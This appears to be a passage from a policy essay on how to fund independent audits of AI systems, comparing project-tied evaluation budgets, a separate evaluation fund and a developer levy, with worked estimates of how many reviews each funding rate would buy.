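Most of these plans assume that AI companies are rich and that reviews already happen. Galdon Clavell and Magaard start from places where reviews are rare. Across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia, they count fewer than 20 published audits and assessments in a decade, though researchers have documented 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone.

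Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that evaluation capacity grows when there is funded demand for it. They want development banks, charities and governments to make independent evaluation a condition of paying for an AI system, and to budget for it "inside the deployment budget rather than beside it." A separate fund for audits is easy to leave empty. Brazil's national AI plan, for example, assigns less than half a percent of about $4.25 billion to oversight and governance. The paper comes from the nonprofit arm of Eticas, which sells audits, so its authors would probably gain from such a rule, though that doesn't make them wrong about how few audits exist.

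Those who favor separation would object that a project manager who controls the evaluation money can pick a friendly evaluator, shrink the scope, or spend the money on something else when the project runs late. Galdon Clavell and Magaard give good evidence for this. In one Latin American country, Eticas audited a system that scored the risk to 3.9 million children, and found that it mostly detected poverty. Eticas delivered the report in March 2020, but the institution that commissioned it has never released it.

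Adan and colleagues agree that project money can produce good individual evaluations, but they argue that it's a poor way to sustain an evaluator. Projects end, but an evaluator needs permanent staff and its own computing power to keep up with changing AI models.

The two sides disagree less than it seems, because a project can pay for its review without controlling the money. Suppose a development bank lends a ministry $20 million for an AI system that decides who gets welfare payments. The loan agreement reserves 2 percent, or $400,000, for evaluation. The bank sends that money to a separate fund on signing day, so the ministry can't recover it by skipping the review. The fund's administrator picks the evaluator and agrees on the scope, and the loan agreement gives the evaluator the right to publish.

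The bank shouldn't pick the evaluator either, since the officials who approved the loan want it to look like a success.

A fixed percentage would often be the wrong amount for a single project. Two percent of a $500,000 project is $10,000, but even a cheap system can wrongly cut off payments to thousands of families. The administrator should therefore be able to move money between projects according to risk. If 100 projects have budgets averaging $5 million, the fund receives $10 million, which could pay for permanent staff and computers as well as the reviews. This partly answers Adan and colleagues, as long as new projects keep arriving.

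A small funding tie remains because the fund's income depends on banks approving more AI projects. But because the money is collected at the start of each project, halting a bad one never reduces the income the fund expected from it.

### How many reviews a levy would buy

Suppose a levy covers AI developers with combined yearly sales of $100 billion. At a rate of 0.1 percent, the pool receives $100 million a year. The administrator spends 60 percent on regular reviews, 20 percent on repeat tests and incident inquiries, 10 percent on training and better methods, and 10 percent on running the fund and reporting to the public.

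The cost of a review is harder to estimate. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, an online news summary, reports that AVERI, an institute Brundage founded to promote AI auditing, sought $13 million to fund 14 staff for two years. That is about $464,000 per person per year, including overheads. At that rate, a team like Apollo Research's at OpenAI, with six people working for four months, would cost about $930,000. Adding $400,000 for computing, roughly what METR used in its inquiry into OpenAI's agents, brings the total to about $1.33 million. A deeper review might cost three times as much.

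| Levy rate | Total raised | Regular reviews at $1.33 million each | Regular reviews at $4 million each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | $20 million | 9 | 3 |
| 0.1% | $100 million | 45 | 15 |
| 0.5% | $500 million | 226 | 75 |

A 0.1 percent charge could pay for seven or eight of the cheaper reviews a year for each of six developers, and customers would barely notice it. Even the lowest rate would pay for at least one cheaper review of each developer.

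The highest rate would probably raise more money than the pool could use well at first. Each of the cheaper reviews takes two years of staff time, so 226 of them would need about 450 full-time reviewers. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worldwide worked full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI. A pool that hired that many people at once would have to accept inexperienced reviewers or take experienced ones from existing evaluators. It would make more sense to start at around 0.1 percent, spend some of the money on training, and raise the budget as the number of good reviewers grows.
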